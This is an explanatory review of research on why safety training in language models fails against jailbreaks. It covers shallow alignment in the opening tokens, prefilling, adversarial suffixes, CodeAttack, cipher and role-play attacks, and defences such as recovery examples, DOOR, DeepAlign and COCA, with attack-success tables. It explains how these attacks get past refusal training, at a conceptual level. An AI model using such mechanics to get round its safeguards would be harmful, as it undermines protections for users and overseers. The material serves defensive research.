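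To check whether training takes the shortcut, the researchers collected harmful answers to the 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran the base and safety-trained versions of each model over this text and compared their predictions at every position using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\sum_v \pi_{\text{trained}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v)},$$

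where $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on, for both Llama and Gemma.

This measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. Qi and colleagues mention earlier research, not about safety, which also found that base and chat-trained models differ less as the text gets longer. Chat training in general seems to have most of its effect near the start of an answer, so a model with adequate safety training could produce the same curve.

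*Align in Depth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that a newer model, Llama 3 8B, assigned to each successive token of a harmful answer. The safety-trained version assigned a very low probability to the first token. For the second through eighth tokens, it assigned about the same probability as the base version did, and sometimes a higher one.

Qi and colleagues tested the claim directly by prefilling Llama 2 7B Chat's response with the opening tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. It gave a harmful answer 42.1% of the time with five tokens prefilled and 57.0% with 40, so most of the effect comes from the first five tokens. But even with 40 tokens prefilled, in 43% of cases the model still didn't produce a fully harmful answer, so its training did have some effect beyond the opening.

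### Why training would stop so early

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write example refusals do not begin them with part of a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it generates itself. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that would follow one.

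In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. Each token in a training answer contributes a gradient, which determines how the network's weights change. They argue that early tokens produce stronger gradients, partly because they influence every later prediction, and that the signal from later tokens is too weak to complete the safety training in that part of the answer.

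Their most interesting evidence comes from an experiment that involved no further training. They ran the base and trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B side by side and, at each step, penalised the tokens to which the base version gave a higher probability than the trained one did. This cut the success rate of prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2%. Because the penalty only exaggerates an existing difference between the two versions, the result suggests that safety training had moved the later predictions in a useful direction, but not far enough. It is hard to say what that difference consists of, though, because the tokens that most often had a higher probability in the base version were punctuation marks, line breaks and other formatting.

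### Recovery examples

If the data are the problem, new data might fix it. Qi and colleagues wrote what they call safety recovery examples, in which the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ suddenly give way to a refusal $r$. Training minimises

$$-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k}),$$

so the model learns to refuse even when its answer has already gone wrong. The resulting text is incoherent, and no human annotator would be likely to write it.

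They further trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 such combinations of request, harmful answer and refusal. Half the time $k$ was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's general behaviour, they also included harmless requests paired with the answers it gave before this training. The loss only rewards the refusal and never directly penalises the harmful answer, so the method isn't contrastive in the way DPO is, even though it uses safe and unsafe text together.

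The table gives attack success rates in percent. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are other sets of harmful requests. In the sampling attack, the attacker generates answers under many randomness settings and keeps the most harmful one.

| Attack on Llama 2 7B Chat | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
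| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG suffixes, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG suffixes, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The model lost little general quality. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

Prefilling is an in-distribution attack here, since the training examples are prefilled answers. The suffix and sampling results are better evidence that the training generalizes to unseen attacks, because the recovery examples contained neither. The model resisted both attacks much better after training. This is expected under the shallow-alignment account, since GCG suffixes are optimized to produce an agreeable opening and heavy random sampling sometimes produces one by chance.

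### What the remaining 19% implies

A suffix must do more than produce an agreeable opening, because otherwise it could not do much better than prefilling, where the attacker writes the opening in. On the HEx-PHI requests, suffixes succeeded against the retrained model 18.4% of the time, while prefilling succeeded at most 4.5% of the time. Suffixes did better even though Qi and colleagues tested them with Meta's safety-focused system prompt and tested prefilling without one. A likely difference is that the suffix stays in the prompt and can affect every token that follows, whereas the recovery examples taught the model to refuse after plain requests.

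The gap between the models' GCG success rates is more reliable than the exact figure. GCG often fails to find a working suffix, so the researchers ran it ten times against each model and averaged the three most successful runs. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but the result depends on how well the search goes. Bach and colleagues repeated the comparison on the same model and found that recovery training lowered GCG's success rate from 51.0% (with a standard deviation of 42.9 points) to 1.6%.

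Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They gave four models extra refusal training, then trained fresh copies on the same requests and refusals, but with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer inserted before each refusal. Any difference between the two versions should come from the inserted tokens. Each cell gives the attack success rate without these tokens, then with them.

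| Model | Prefilling | GCG suffixes | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82.7 → 3.0 | 62.0 → 50.0 | 58.8 → 46.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.5 → 0.2 | 42.0 → 20.0 | 0.4 → 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.0 → 0.6 | 78.0 → 40.0 | 77.5 → 92.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 10.0 → 0.2 | 40.0 → 2.0 | 73.9 → 73.9 |

The inserted openings nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks on all four models and reduced the success rate of suffix attacks by 12 to 38 points. CodeAttack, which hides the request inside a programming task, succeeded more often against two models, less often against one and equally often against the fourth. Extra training of any kind may also make a model more vulnerable. Suffix attacks succeeded against the original Llama 3 8B only 24.0% of the time, less often than against either version that Xie and colleagues retrained.

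An example from Zhang and colleagues suggests why CodeAttack still works. The model wrote about 187 tokens of code before giving any practically useful harmful information. A model that has learned to back out after 20 tokens of openly harmful text has no such text to react to at the start of this answer.

### The same shortcut in preference pairs

DPO looks like a natural remedy, because its loss also pushes the harmful answer down. Write $y^s$ for the safe response, $y^h$ for the harmful one, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss for one pair is

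$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^s\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm is how much training has raised the refusal's log-probability, and the second is the same quantity for the harmful answer. Their difference is the margin, $m$, and the constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss depends only on $m$, so training can lower it by making the refusal more likely, the harmful answer less likely, or both.

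Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Each training step moves the model in the direction

$$\beta w\left[\nabla\log\pi(y^s\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y^h\mid x)\right],\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta m}}.$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the pair still influences the model, and it shrinks quickly as the margin grows. The table uses $\beta=0.5$, the value in their experiments. The last column shows how far the harmful answer's probability must have fallen if the refusal has become no more likely.

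| Margin $m$ | Weight $w$ | Fall in the harmful answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 0.27 | 7-fold |
| 5 | 0.076 | 148-fold |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 22,000-fold |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 485-million-fold |

A single token can account for the entire 22,000-fold fall. Suppose training cuts the probability of the harmful answer's first token from 0.1 to 0.0000045 and leaves the probabilities of all later tokens, given the first, unchanged. The probability of the whole answer falls by the same factor, the margin reaches 10, and the pair now has about a seventy-fifth of its initial weight. The refusal may be no more likely than before. DPO can therefore almost stop training on a pair while leaving the weakness that Qi and colleagues described.

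How soon this happens depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 10 still leaves a weight of 0.27. The derivation also simplifies considerably by treating a whole response as a single choice, but measurements of the trained models agree with it. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO changed the output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens. When they supplied a harmful opening, the DPO-trained model gave refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model did.

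They also worry that DPO may make some responses outside the pair more likely. DPO raises the score of one response and lowers the score of another, but its loss doesn't directly constrain the rest, which also change because the model's weights affect every response.

### DOOR

Zhao and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), gives each goal its own term instead of rewarding the difference:

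$$L_{\text{DOOR}}=-\log\pi(y^s\mid x,y^h_{<k})-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^h\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^h\mid x)}\right).$$

The first term is the recovery objective, which trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening of random length. The second is NPO, which weakens as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Success on the second term no longer reduces the weight on the first, so the training signal for refusal fades only when the refusal is already close to certain. The gradient also contains a small term that lowers the score of every response, which Zhao and colleagues expect to help against unfamiliar inputs.

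A second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal. Token $t$ gets the weight

$$\left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)}\right)^{1/\tau},$$

where $\pi^*$ comes from a safer model, in practice one trained with DPO, and $\tau$ is 5. If the safer model makes the word "cannot" 32 times more likely at some point, the word gets a weight of 2.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 400 safety examples and 400 ordinary ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent. AutoDAN is a search algorithm that, unlike GCG, looks for readable text.

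| Llama 3 8B | Prefilling | GCG suffixes | AutoDAN | Conversation of 2 to 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 |
| Recovery examples | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 8.8 | 44.7 |
| Circuit breaking (public model) | 33.8 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.3 |

DOOR and recovery examples can be compared fairly because both used harmful openings in training. DOOR did slightly better on all four attacks. The DPO row is harder to interpret because Zhao and colleagues trained DPO both with and without harmful openings, and the row is not labeled with the version used. They found that the openings helped DPO less than they helped ordinary refusal training, as the gradient analysis would predict. DPO's supposed weakness disappears outside prefilling, and it performed as well as recovery examples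 against both kinds of search.

The suffixes, AutoDAN prompts and conversations all came from attacks on the original model, and the researchers replayed them against the other models. None of the attackers adapted to a defence, so the low success rates for suffixes are weaker evidence about robustness than the rates Qi and colleagues obtained by running a new search against each model.

### Prefilling and long conversations

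The refusal-based methods and circuit breaking have nearly opposite strengths in these results. Recovery examples cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 7.1% but barely changed the rate for long conversations. DOOR lowered the conversation rate from 52.1% to 48.9%, a difference of about three of the 94 conversations in the test. Circuit breaking lowered it to 21.3% but left the prefilling rate at 33.8%.

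Zhao and colleagues suggest that resistance to prefilling reliably indicates resistance to attacks in general. That seems roughly true of their own methods, but not of circuit breaking, which has the best result on three attacks and a poor one on prefilling.

The poor result is in dispute. In tests of circuit breaking on Llama 3 8B, Zou and colleagues had reported 3.3% for prefilling, and Xie and colleagues later found 0.6%. The three studies used different requests and different judges. Zhao and colleagues took their requests from SORRY-Bench, which covers 45 categories of harm, probably including some that circuit breaking's training data did not. Their judge may also have counted the prefilled words, or the nonsense after them, as a violation. One table is not enough evidence to conclude that circuit breaking is weak against prefilling.

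In the conversation tests, every trained model had to continue from earlier replies written by the original model, so it appeared to have been cooperating all along. A model that would have refused at the third turn could not do so. This resembles prefilling on a larger scale, and recovery training did not help with it. In all the recovery examples, the model broke off within a single answer to an openly harmful request, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that recovery training didn't help because its data lacked long conversations.

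### Harmful and harmless answers grow harder to tell apart

Shallow alignment is a claim about output probabilities, but a similar claim can be made about a model's internal representations. Zhang and colleagues tested whether these representations still distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one after the model has started answering. They took successful jailbreaks of Llama 3 8B, wrote harmless versions of the requests disguised in the same way, and collected answers to both. They trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and token position.

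Before the answer began, such a classifier was nearly perfect on plain requests and about 80% accurate on disguised ones. In the original model, the classifier's accuracy fell after the answers started to contain useful harmful information, even though the harm was becoming explicit in the model's own text.

This is compatible with the success of Zou and colleagues' probe, which caught most harmful answers from the same model, because a monitor that can stop the answer at any token needs to detect harm only once. A classifier's accuracy also measures what information can be read out of the network, and the network may not use that information when it generates its next word.

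Zhang and colleagues built a defence called DeepAlign on this observation. It shows the model a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer, and then a harmless answer to a cleaned-up version of the request. Training moves the representations in a direction calculated by subtracting the harmful text's representation from the safe text's. A second loss term holds representations of ordinary text in place. The harmful examples came from circuit breaking's training set and contained none of the test attacks.

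On Llama 3 8B, DeepAlign reduced CodeAttack's success rate from 89.8% to zero, while circuit breaking reduced it to 45.2%. The researchers also tried FLRT, which searches for a long prompt that makes the model imitate a corrupted copy of itself. It succeeded on 94.6% of requests against the original model, 81.0% against circuit breaking and 6.0% against DeepAlign. DeepAlign also made the later representations of harmful and harmless answers easier to separate, although the researchers measured this on text from the original model.

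These results are better than those from recovery examples, although both methods train the model on what to do after a harmful opening. To find out which part of the method matters, Zhang and colleagues kept this training setup and changed only the direction of movement. SCAV, in the last column, is an attack that alters the representations directly.

| Direction of movement | CodeAttack | FLRT | SCAV |
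|---|---|---|---|
| From harmful text towards a relevant safe answer | 0 | 2 | 7.9 |
| Towards the safe answer only | 53.5 | 92 | 8.8 |
| Away from the harmful text only | 13.3 | 80 | 72.1 |
| From harmful text towards a refusal | 0 | 76 | 63.1 |

Training reached equally far into the answer in every version, yet FLRT's success rate ranged from 2% to 92%, so depth was clearly not enough. The model also had to learn the right contrast, and a stock refusal was a poor choice for the safe side of that contrast.

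### A defence that moves the decision

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, drew a different lesson from Qi and colleagues' work. If a few early tokens determine the rest of the response, a developer can have the model use those tokens to decide whether to comply. Their system prompt instructs the model to write a short assessment of what the user really wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning improves the decision at the last turn of a conversation. In one version, the reward depends only on whether the decision matches the conversation's known label. In the other, a judge scores the reply, and the model can also choose to redirect the user.

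The researchers compared the trained model with an untrained one under the same prompt. The divergence between them was spread across the assessment, peaked around the decision rather than at the first few tokens, and then faded. This is a counterexample to the idea that safety training must act on the opening words. It does not make the defence deep, however, because training changed the reply much less than the text before it.

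Ma and colleagues compared several methods using the same training conversations. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers, both averaged over five sets of multi-turn attacks and for the hardest set, which people wrote by hand. Three of the five sets, including the hand-written one, used kinds of attack that were absent from training. X-Boundary trains the model's representations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, hand-written | Qwen3 8B, average | Qwen3 8B, hand-written |
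|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 62.0 | 53.9 | 77.7 |
| Imitating safe replies | 24.1 | 44.9 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| DPO | 30.6 | 53.3 | 19.8 | 46.4 |
| X-Boundary | 13.7 | 48.0 | 35.4 | 72.6 |
| ShallowDefend, reward for the label | 9.6 | 41.5 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| ShallowDefend, reward from a judge | 7.1 | 28.9 | 12.4 | 36.9 |

On Llama, training the representations beat DPO by a wide margin on average, consistent with Zhao and colleagues' conversation results for circuit breaking. On Qwen3, DPO did better. X-Boundary needed different settings for Qwen3 before it had any effect, so its weak result there may be partly due to tuning. Either way, training the representations does not consistently work better than training the outputs in long conversations.

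ShallowDefend had the lowest average on both models, but the label-reward version of Llama wrongly refused 20.4% of the harmless requests in a standard test, up from 10.0%. The attackers followed fixed scripts and could not adapt to the defence.

### Whether shallowness causes jailbreaks

The evidence that shallow safety training makes models vulnerable to prefilling is about as strong as any causal evidence in this field. Adding a refusal opening makes a model without safety training mostly safe, and adding a harmful opening makes a safety-trained model unsafe. Training on harmful openings removes most of this vulnerability, and Xie and colleagues' matched comparison rules out the simple explanation that the improvement came from the extra refusal training.

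Ma and colleagues ran similar interventions on the decision word, using 104 final turns from multi-turn attacks. Even the untrained models gave safe replies every time when the researchers forced a decision to refuse. When the researchers forced a decision to comply, the untrained models mostly gave harmful answers, while the trained ones stayed much safer. The early decision therefore affects the reply, but training also changed what the models write after deciding to comply. The researchers then forced a refusal and prefilled the start of a harmful reply after it. A few prefilled tokens undid most of the untrained models' safety. Training made this decline much more gradual in Llama but helped only a little in Qwen3, although Qwen3 had resisted the conversations very well without the prefill.

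That last result is hard to reconcile with the view that shallow safety training is a general cause of jailbreaks. A model with almost no protection beyond its first few tokens can still withstand most attacks from users, provided that it starts by refusing harmful requests and nobody else can write part of its answer. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the start of the answer, so the model has no chance to open with a refusal. In a long conversation or a disguised programming task, the model writes its own opening but complies when it should refuse.

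Training on harmful openings made suffix attacks less successful in all four of Xie and colleagues' models, so the opening must matter, but half of the requests still got through on Llama 3 8B. The same training made no consistent difference to CodeAttack. Deeper refusal training lets a model stop after it has started a harmful response, but only if it detects that what it is writing is harmful.

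## The case that refusals stop where the training examples stop

Training on harmful openings did little against attacks that hide a request inside code. The model may not treat such a prompt as something to refuse, because its refusal training contained nothing like it. If so, the model remains vulnerable to kinds of input the training didn't cover, however deeply that training changed its answers.

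The idea goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Only mismatched generalization is about what the training examples cover, but the two are hard to separate.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. The attacker might ask for an agreeable opening or forbid the usual wording of a refusal. These instructions look harmless, so the model tends to follow them, which makes a refusal an unlikely continuation. Competing objectives also explain role-play prompts, which give many instructions about how to play a character, and adversarial suffixes, which attackers find by searching for strings that produce an agreeable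 opening.

Mismatched generalization arises because safety training uses a much smaller and more uniform set of data than the vast range of text from which a model learns to read ciphers, foreign languages and computer code. As a result, the model has the skill to answer some prompts that it has never learned to refuse. This explains why jailbreaks can work by using encoding, translation, substituted synonyms or unusual output formats, or by burying a request in a list of unrelated ones.

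Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of spring 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing and judged the answers by hand. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful answer. Base64 is a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

| Attack | Proposed explanation | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
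|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | | 3 | 0 |
| Most successful role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75 | 0 |
| Agreeable opening | Competing objectives | 22 | 0 |
| Ban on refusal wording | Competing objectives | 25 | 16 |
| Base64 encoding | Mismatched generalization | 34 | 38 |
| Request among unrelated ones | Mismatched generalization | 44 | 47 |
| Largest combination of techniques | Both | 94 | 81 |
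| Any of 28 attacks | | 100 | 100 |

Two controls show that the content of the instructions mattered. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to begin with a neutral greeting instead of an agreeable phrase, the rate fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the rules about refusal wording, it fell from 25% to zero.

The results for Claude v1.3 are the best evidence for the coverage view. Anthropic had apparently trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. Three of the four popular role-play prompts in the test never worked on it, and the fourth worked 9% of the time. Claude even refused a harmless request in the same role-play format, which suggests that it had learned to refuse the format. But encoding requests in Base64 worked about as well on Claude as on GPT-4.

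That result also makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Role-play is supposed to work because the model's objectives compete. Anthropic's extra training did not remove that competition, but it seems to have stopped the attack anyway by including role-play in the training examples.

### Why a larger model may not help

Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not close these gaps and could open new ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, because it mostly couldn't decode them. GPT-4 could, and gave harmful answers to 34%. With the most successful role-play prompt, however, the rate fell from 97% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 75% on GPT-4.

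A bigger model picks up new abilities from its general training without anyone planning for them, but the safety data covers those abilities only if someone thinks to extend it. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called safety-capability parity. They doubted that scale would resolve competing objectives either. The reinforcement learning objective behind OpenAI's models included terms that kept the model close to its original text predictions, so the conflict was part of the objective whatever the model's size.

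This is an argument against relying on scale alone. The comparison can't show that a larger model generalizes worse from the same safety data, because OpenAI's two models probably differed in their safety training as well as their size. Wei and colleagues couldn't inspect that training and only inferred that Base64 was missing from it.

Researchers have continued to study the success of combined attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists individually can succeed when combined, and treats the result as evidence of mismatched generalization. If combinations count as new inputs, a developer who covers every known technique still leaves many combinations uncovered.

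### What safety training changed in a small artificial language

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided the problem of unknown training data by inventing a language and training small models on it. Each prompt has a text part and a task part. The text part is a string of symbols generated by a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that expands a starting symbol step by step, choosing among the options at random. The task part names two operations to carry out on the string, each of which replaces every symbol with another according to a fixed table.

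Nothing in such a language is dangerous, so the researchers labelled some combinations of task and text as unsafe. They used combinations because whether an English request is safe depends on both the task and its subject. Designing a bicycle and explaining the history of bombs are both fine, but designing a bomb is not.

The models first learned the grammar and the operations, then how to follow instructions. Safety training then taught them to answer unsafe prompts with a single "null" token. Jain and colleagues compared three methods of safety training: imitating refusals, DPO, and a form of unlearning that also makes the unwanted answer less likely.

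To reproduce mismatched generalization, the researchers gave some operations a second name and left that name out of the safety training. The model had already learned that both names meant the same thing, much as a multilingual model knows the word for "bomb" in several languages. To reproduce competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe elements in one prompt.

They then examined how safety training had changed the network's weights. Write $W$ for a weight matrix before safety training, $\Delta W$ for the change, and $a$ for the vector that enters the layer. After training, the layer computes

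$$(W+\Delta W)a = Wa+\Delta W a.$$

A few directions dominated the change. Along one of them, the added part is

$$\sigma\,u\,(v^\top a),$$

where $v$ is the pattern that triggers the change, $u$ is the direction it adds to the output, and $\sigma$ is its strength. The trigger patterns matched unsafe inputs and hardly matched safe ones. The added directions were mostly ones that $W$ could not produce by itself. Safety training had in effect attached a small detector to the network and left the rest almost as it was. In later layers, the detector's output moved unsafe prompts into a cluster of their own.

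A made-up example shows how an attack gets past the detector. Let $\sigma=10$, and suppose the match $v^\top a$ is 0.8 for a plain unsafe prompt and 0.05 for a safe one. The detector adds 8 units to the unsafe prompt and 0.5 to the safe one. A disguised unsafe prompt with a match of 0.1 gets only 1 unit, so the network handles it almost like the safe prompt.

Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks produced internal activations resembling those of safe prompts, and that $\Delta W$ barely affected those activations. DPO separated safe from unsafe prompts more widely than imitation did, and it made attacks harder to construct. Yet against one DPO-trained model, the two attacks based on competing objectives succeeded 97.2% and 31.5% of the time.

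The researchers could also strengthen the detector after training by multiplying $\Delta W$ by more than one. This made the imitation-trained model more resistant to jailbreaks without harming its performance on safe prompts. But a strong enough detector would start refusing safe prompts too, since doubling $\sigma$ in the example above raises both the disguised prompt's share, from 1 unit to 2, and the safe prompt's, from 0.5 to 1.

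The analysis covered only successful attacks, so some resemblance to safe prompts is to be expected. The researchers found similar clusters and weight changes in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but there they compared the original models with the chat versions, which differ by much more than safety training. Real jailbreaks also do not all suppress the network's harm signal. Chua and colleagues found that rewording attacks suppressed it while role-play attacks left it on, so the missed-detector account fits the rewording attacks better.

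### What a boundary learns from ordinary requests

If all the unsafe training examples are blunt requests in English, blunt wording predicts the label about as well as harmful intent does, and training can reduce a contrastive loss to zero using either. Pushing the safe and unsafe examples further apart increases the distance between "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb", but it does not determine how the model will represent an encoded version of the bomb request.

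Harmless examples with alarming wording help because they make blunt wording a less reliable sign of a harmful request. But they don't add the encodings missing from the training data. A developer can have a model that makes few mistakes on either harmful or harmless requests in plain English, and still know almost nothing about how it will treat other inputs.

### Where this view and the first-few-tokens view disagree

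The two views imply different training data. If safety training is too shallow, developers should keep the plain requests and teach the model to recover when a response starts out harmful. If the training is too narrow, they should add disguised requests, which can be paired with ordinary refusals.

Attacks that disguise the request can help show whether jailbreaks succeed because safety training is too shallow or because its examples don't cover the attack. Deeper training on plain requests should help a model resist the disguise only if shallowness is the problem. Xie and colleagues tested this on four small models. Deeper training nearly eliminated prefilling attacks but had no consistent effect on CodeAttack, which disguises the request, so poor coverage better explains why CodeAttack works.

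Prefilling seems to count against the coverage view, because a few prefilled tokens are often enough to get a harmful answer even to a plain request of the kind the training covered. A defender of the view can reply that the network reads the prefilled words as part of its input, and that its training never included that input either. Qi and colleagues gave nearly the same explanation, noting that ordinary training data contain no refusals after a harmful opening. If this is right, shallow alignment is one of many gaps in coverage, and deeper training closes only that one.

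### Reasoning about the rule

Both views treat refusal as a habit learned from examples. A model that first works out what the user is asking for, then compares it with a written rule, might not need an example of every disguise. The forum essay *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* gives some reason to doubt this. It uses jailbreaks to argue against the hope that models will turn out well because they already reason well about morality. The proposed remedy is to make the model do that reasoning before it answers.

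OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for o1, one of its first reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the answer. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that had no safety training. It put the relevant safety policy in the model's instructions, collected chains of thought that referred to it, then deleted the policy from the instructions. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, with a reward model that was given the policy and scored the answers against it.

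OpenAI's published example uses ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. Wei and colleagues had found that GPT-4 mostly could not follow ROT13 and predicted that a later model might, which would open another gap in safety training. In the example, o1's ability to read ROT13 makes the attack possible, but it also lets the model decode the request for help hiding payments from the police, identify the trick, and refuse.

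OpenAI's o1 resisted more of the jailbreaks in the StrongREJECT test set than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. It did not refuse more of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in the XSTest set. OpenAI claimed that o1 generalized strongly to safety problems outside its training data, including encoded and non-English requests. One encoded example cannot establish that, because it counts as an unseen attack only if the safety training contained no encoded requests.

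Soon afterwards, the blogger thezvi also argued in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the test jailbreaks were designed to beat models that answer at once, so the results provided little evidence about attacks aimed at o1's chain of thought. Later work has also qualified the claim about languages. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* reports that, in a small experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, translating the training prompts was not enough and the reasoning needed translating too.

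### COCA

Open models allow a cleaner test because researchers can control all of the safety training. In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 10,000 plain illegal requests and 60,000 ordinary instructions, with no jailbreaks.

Their method, Concept Concentration (COCA), uses GPT-4o to rewrite the training answers by adding a short analysis before each refusal. The analysis describes the request, lists its concepts, identifies the unsafe ones and decides whether to refuse. The researchers then trained a small set of adjustments to the network's attention heads, once on the original refusals and once on the rewritten ones.

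The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. The guideline reasoning column uses data from an earlier method, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025).

| Test | Plain refusals | Guideline reasoning | COCA | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain illegal requests | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Role-play | 47.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Cipher | 20.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
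| Completion attack | 24.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks based on real conversations | 29.3 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 71.8 | 34.4 | 17.1 | 6.3 |
| CodeAttack | 77.0 | 54.0 | 36.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of the six jailbreaks | 44.9 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

The column for plain refusals is direct evidence of the coverage problem. The model almost always refused the kind of request it had trained on, but it failed on nearly half of the jailbreaks. The COCA column shows that training on different answers to the same requests can close much of the gap. None of the six jailbreaks appeared in COCA's training data.

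Yang and colleagues added a written guideline before the PAIR and CodeAttack prompts at test time, so those two results combine the effects of training and instruction. On the other four jailbreaks, the average fell from 30.2% with plain refusals to 2.3% with COCA, so the main finding holds without PAIR and CodeAttack.

The content of the analysis matters as well as its format. When the researchers replaced the specific concepts with one generic phrase about violating guidelines, every type of jailbreak succeeded more often. Long reasoning is also not sufficient by itself. Of the same attacks, 30.4% succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, an early 2025 model that reasons at length.

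Without written reasoning, circuit breaking had a lower average than COCA, though Yang and colleagues note that it often produced nonsense where COCA refused. Representation training and reasoning may well be complementary, since circuit breaking with COCA's data averaged 7.0%.

COCA also includes a theorem that completely erasing a harmful concept from a network's representations does at least as much damage as erasing everything, unless the concept has a simple linear form. The experiments don't depend on this theorem, which is too strong as stated. If a representation has two independent coordinates and only one carries information about harm, replacing that coordinate with its average removes the information and leaves the other coordinate intact.

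### CRAFT

COCA changes what the model writes before it answers. CRAFT, which Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Reasoning Alignment*, proposed, applies a contrastive loss to the reasoning itself. It labels chains of thought as safe, unsafe or in need of a rethink, and takes the network's representation $z$ at the last token of the reasoning. The main term of the loss is

$$\max\left(0,\ \eta-z^\top\mu_{\text{safe}}+z^\top\mu_{\text{unsafe}}\right),$$

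where $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$ are the centres of the two groups. It reaches zero once $z$ is more similar to the safe centre than to the unsafe one by the margin $\eta$.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for reasoning that lies near the safe centre, for a safe final answer, and for agreement between the two. The agreement reward is $1-|p_z-p_y|$, where $p_z$ is a score computed from the representation and $p_y$ is the score of the written answer. A polite refusal that scores 0.95 after reasoning that scores 0.2 gets an agreement reward of only 0.25. This discourages the model from thinking through a harmful plan and then declining to share it.

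Luo and colleagues trained on 2,500 harmful prompts, plus harmless ones to limit over-refusal, from the R2D-R1 collection. They report StrongREJECT scores, which run from 0 for a harmless answer to 1 for a fully harmful one.

| Test of final answers | Qwen3 4B, before → after | DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 0.370 → 0.056 | 0.450 → 0.001 |
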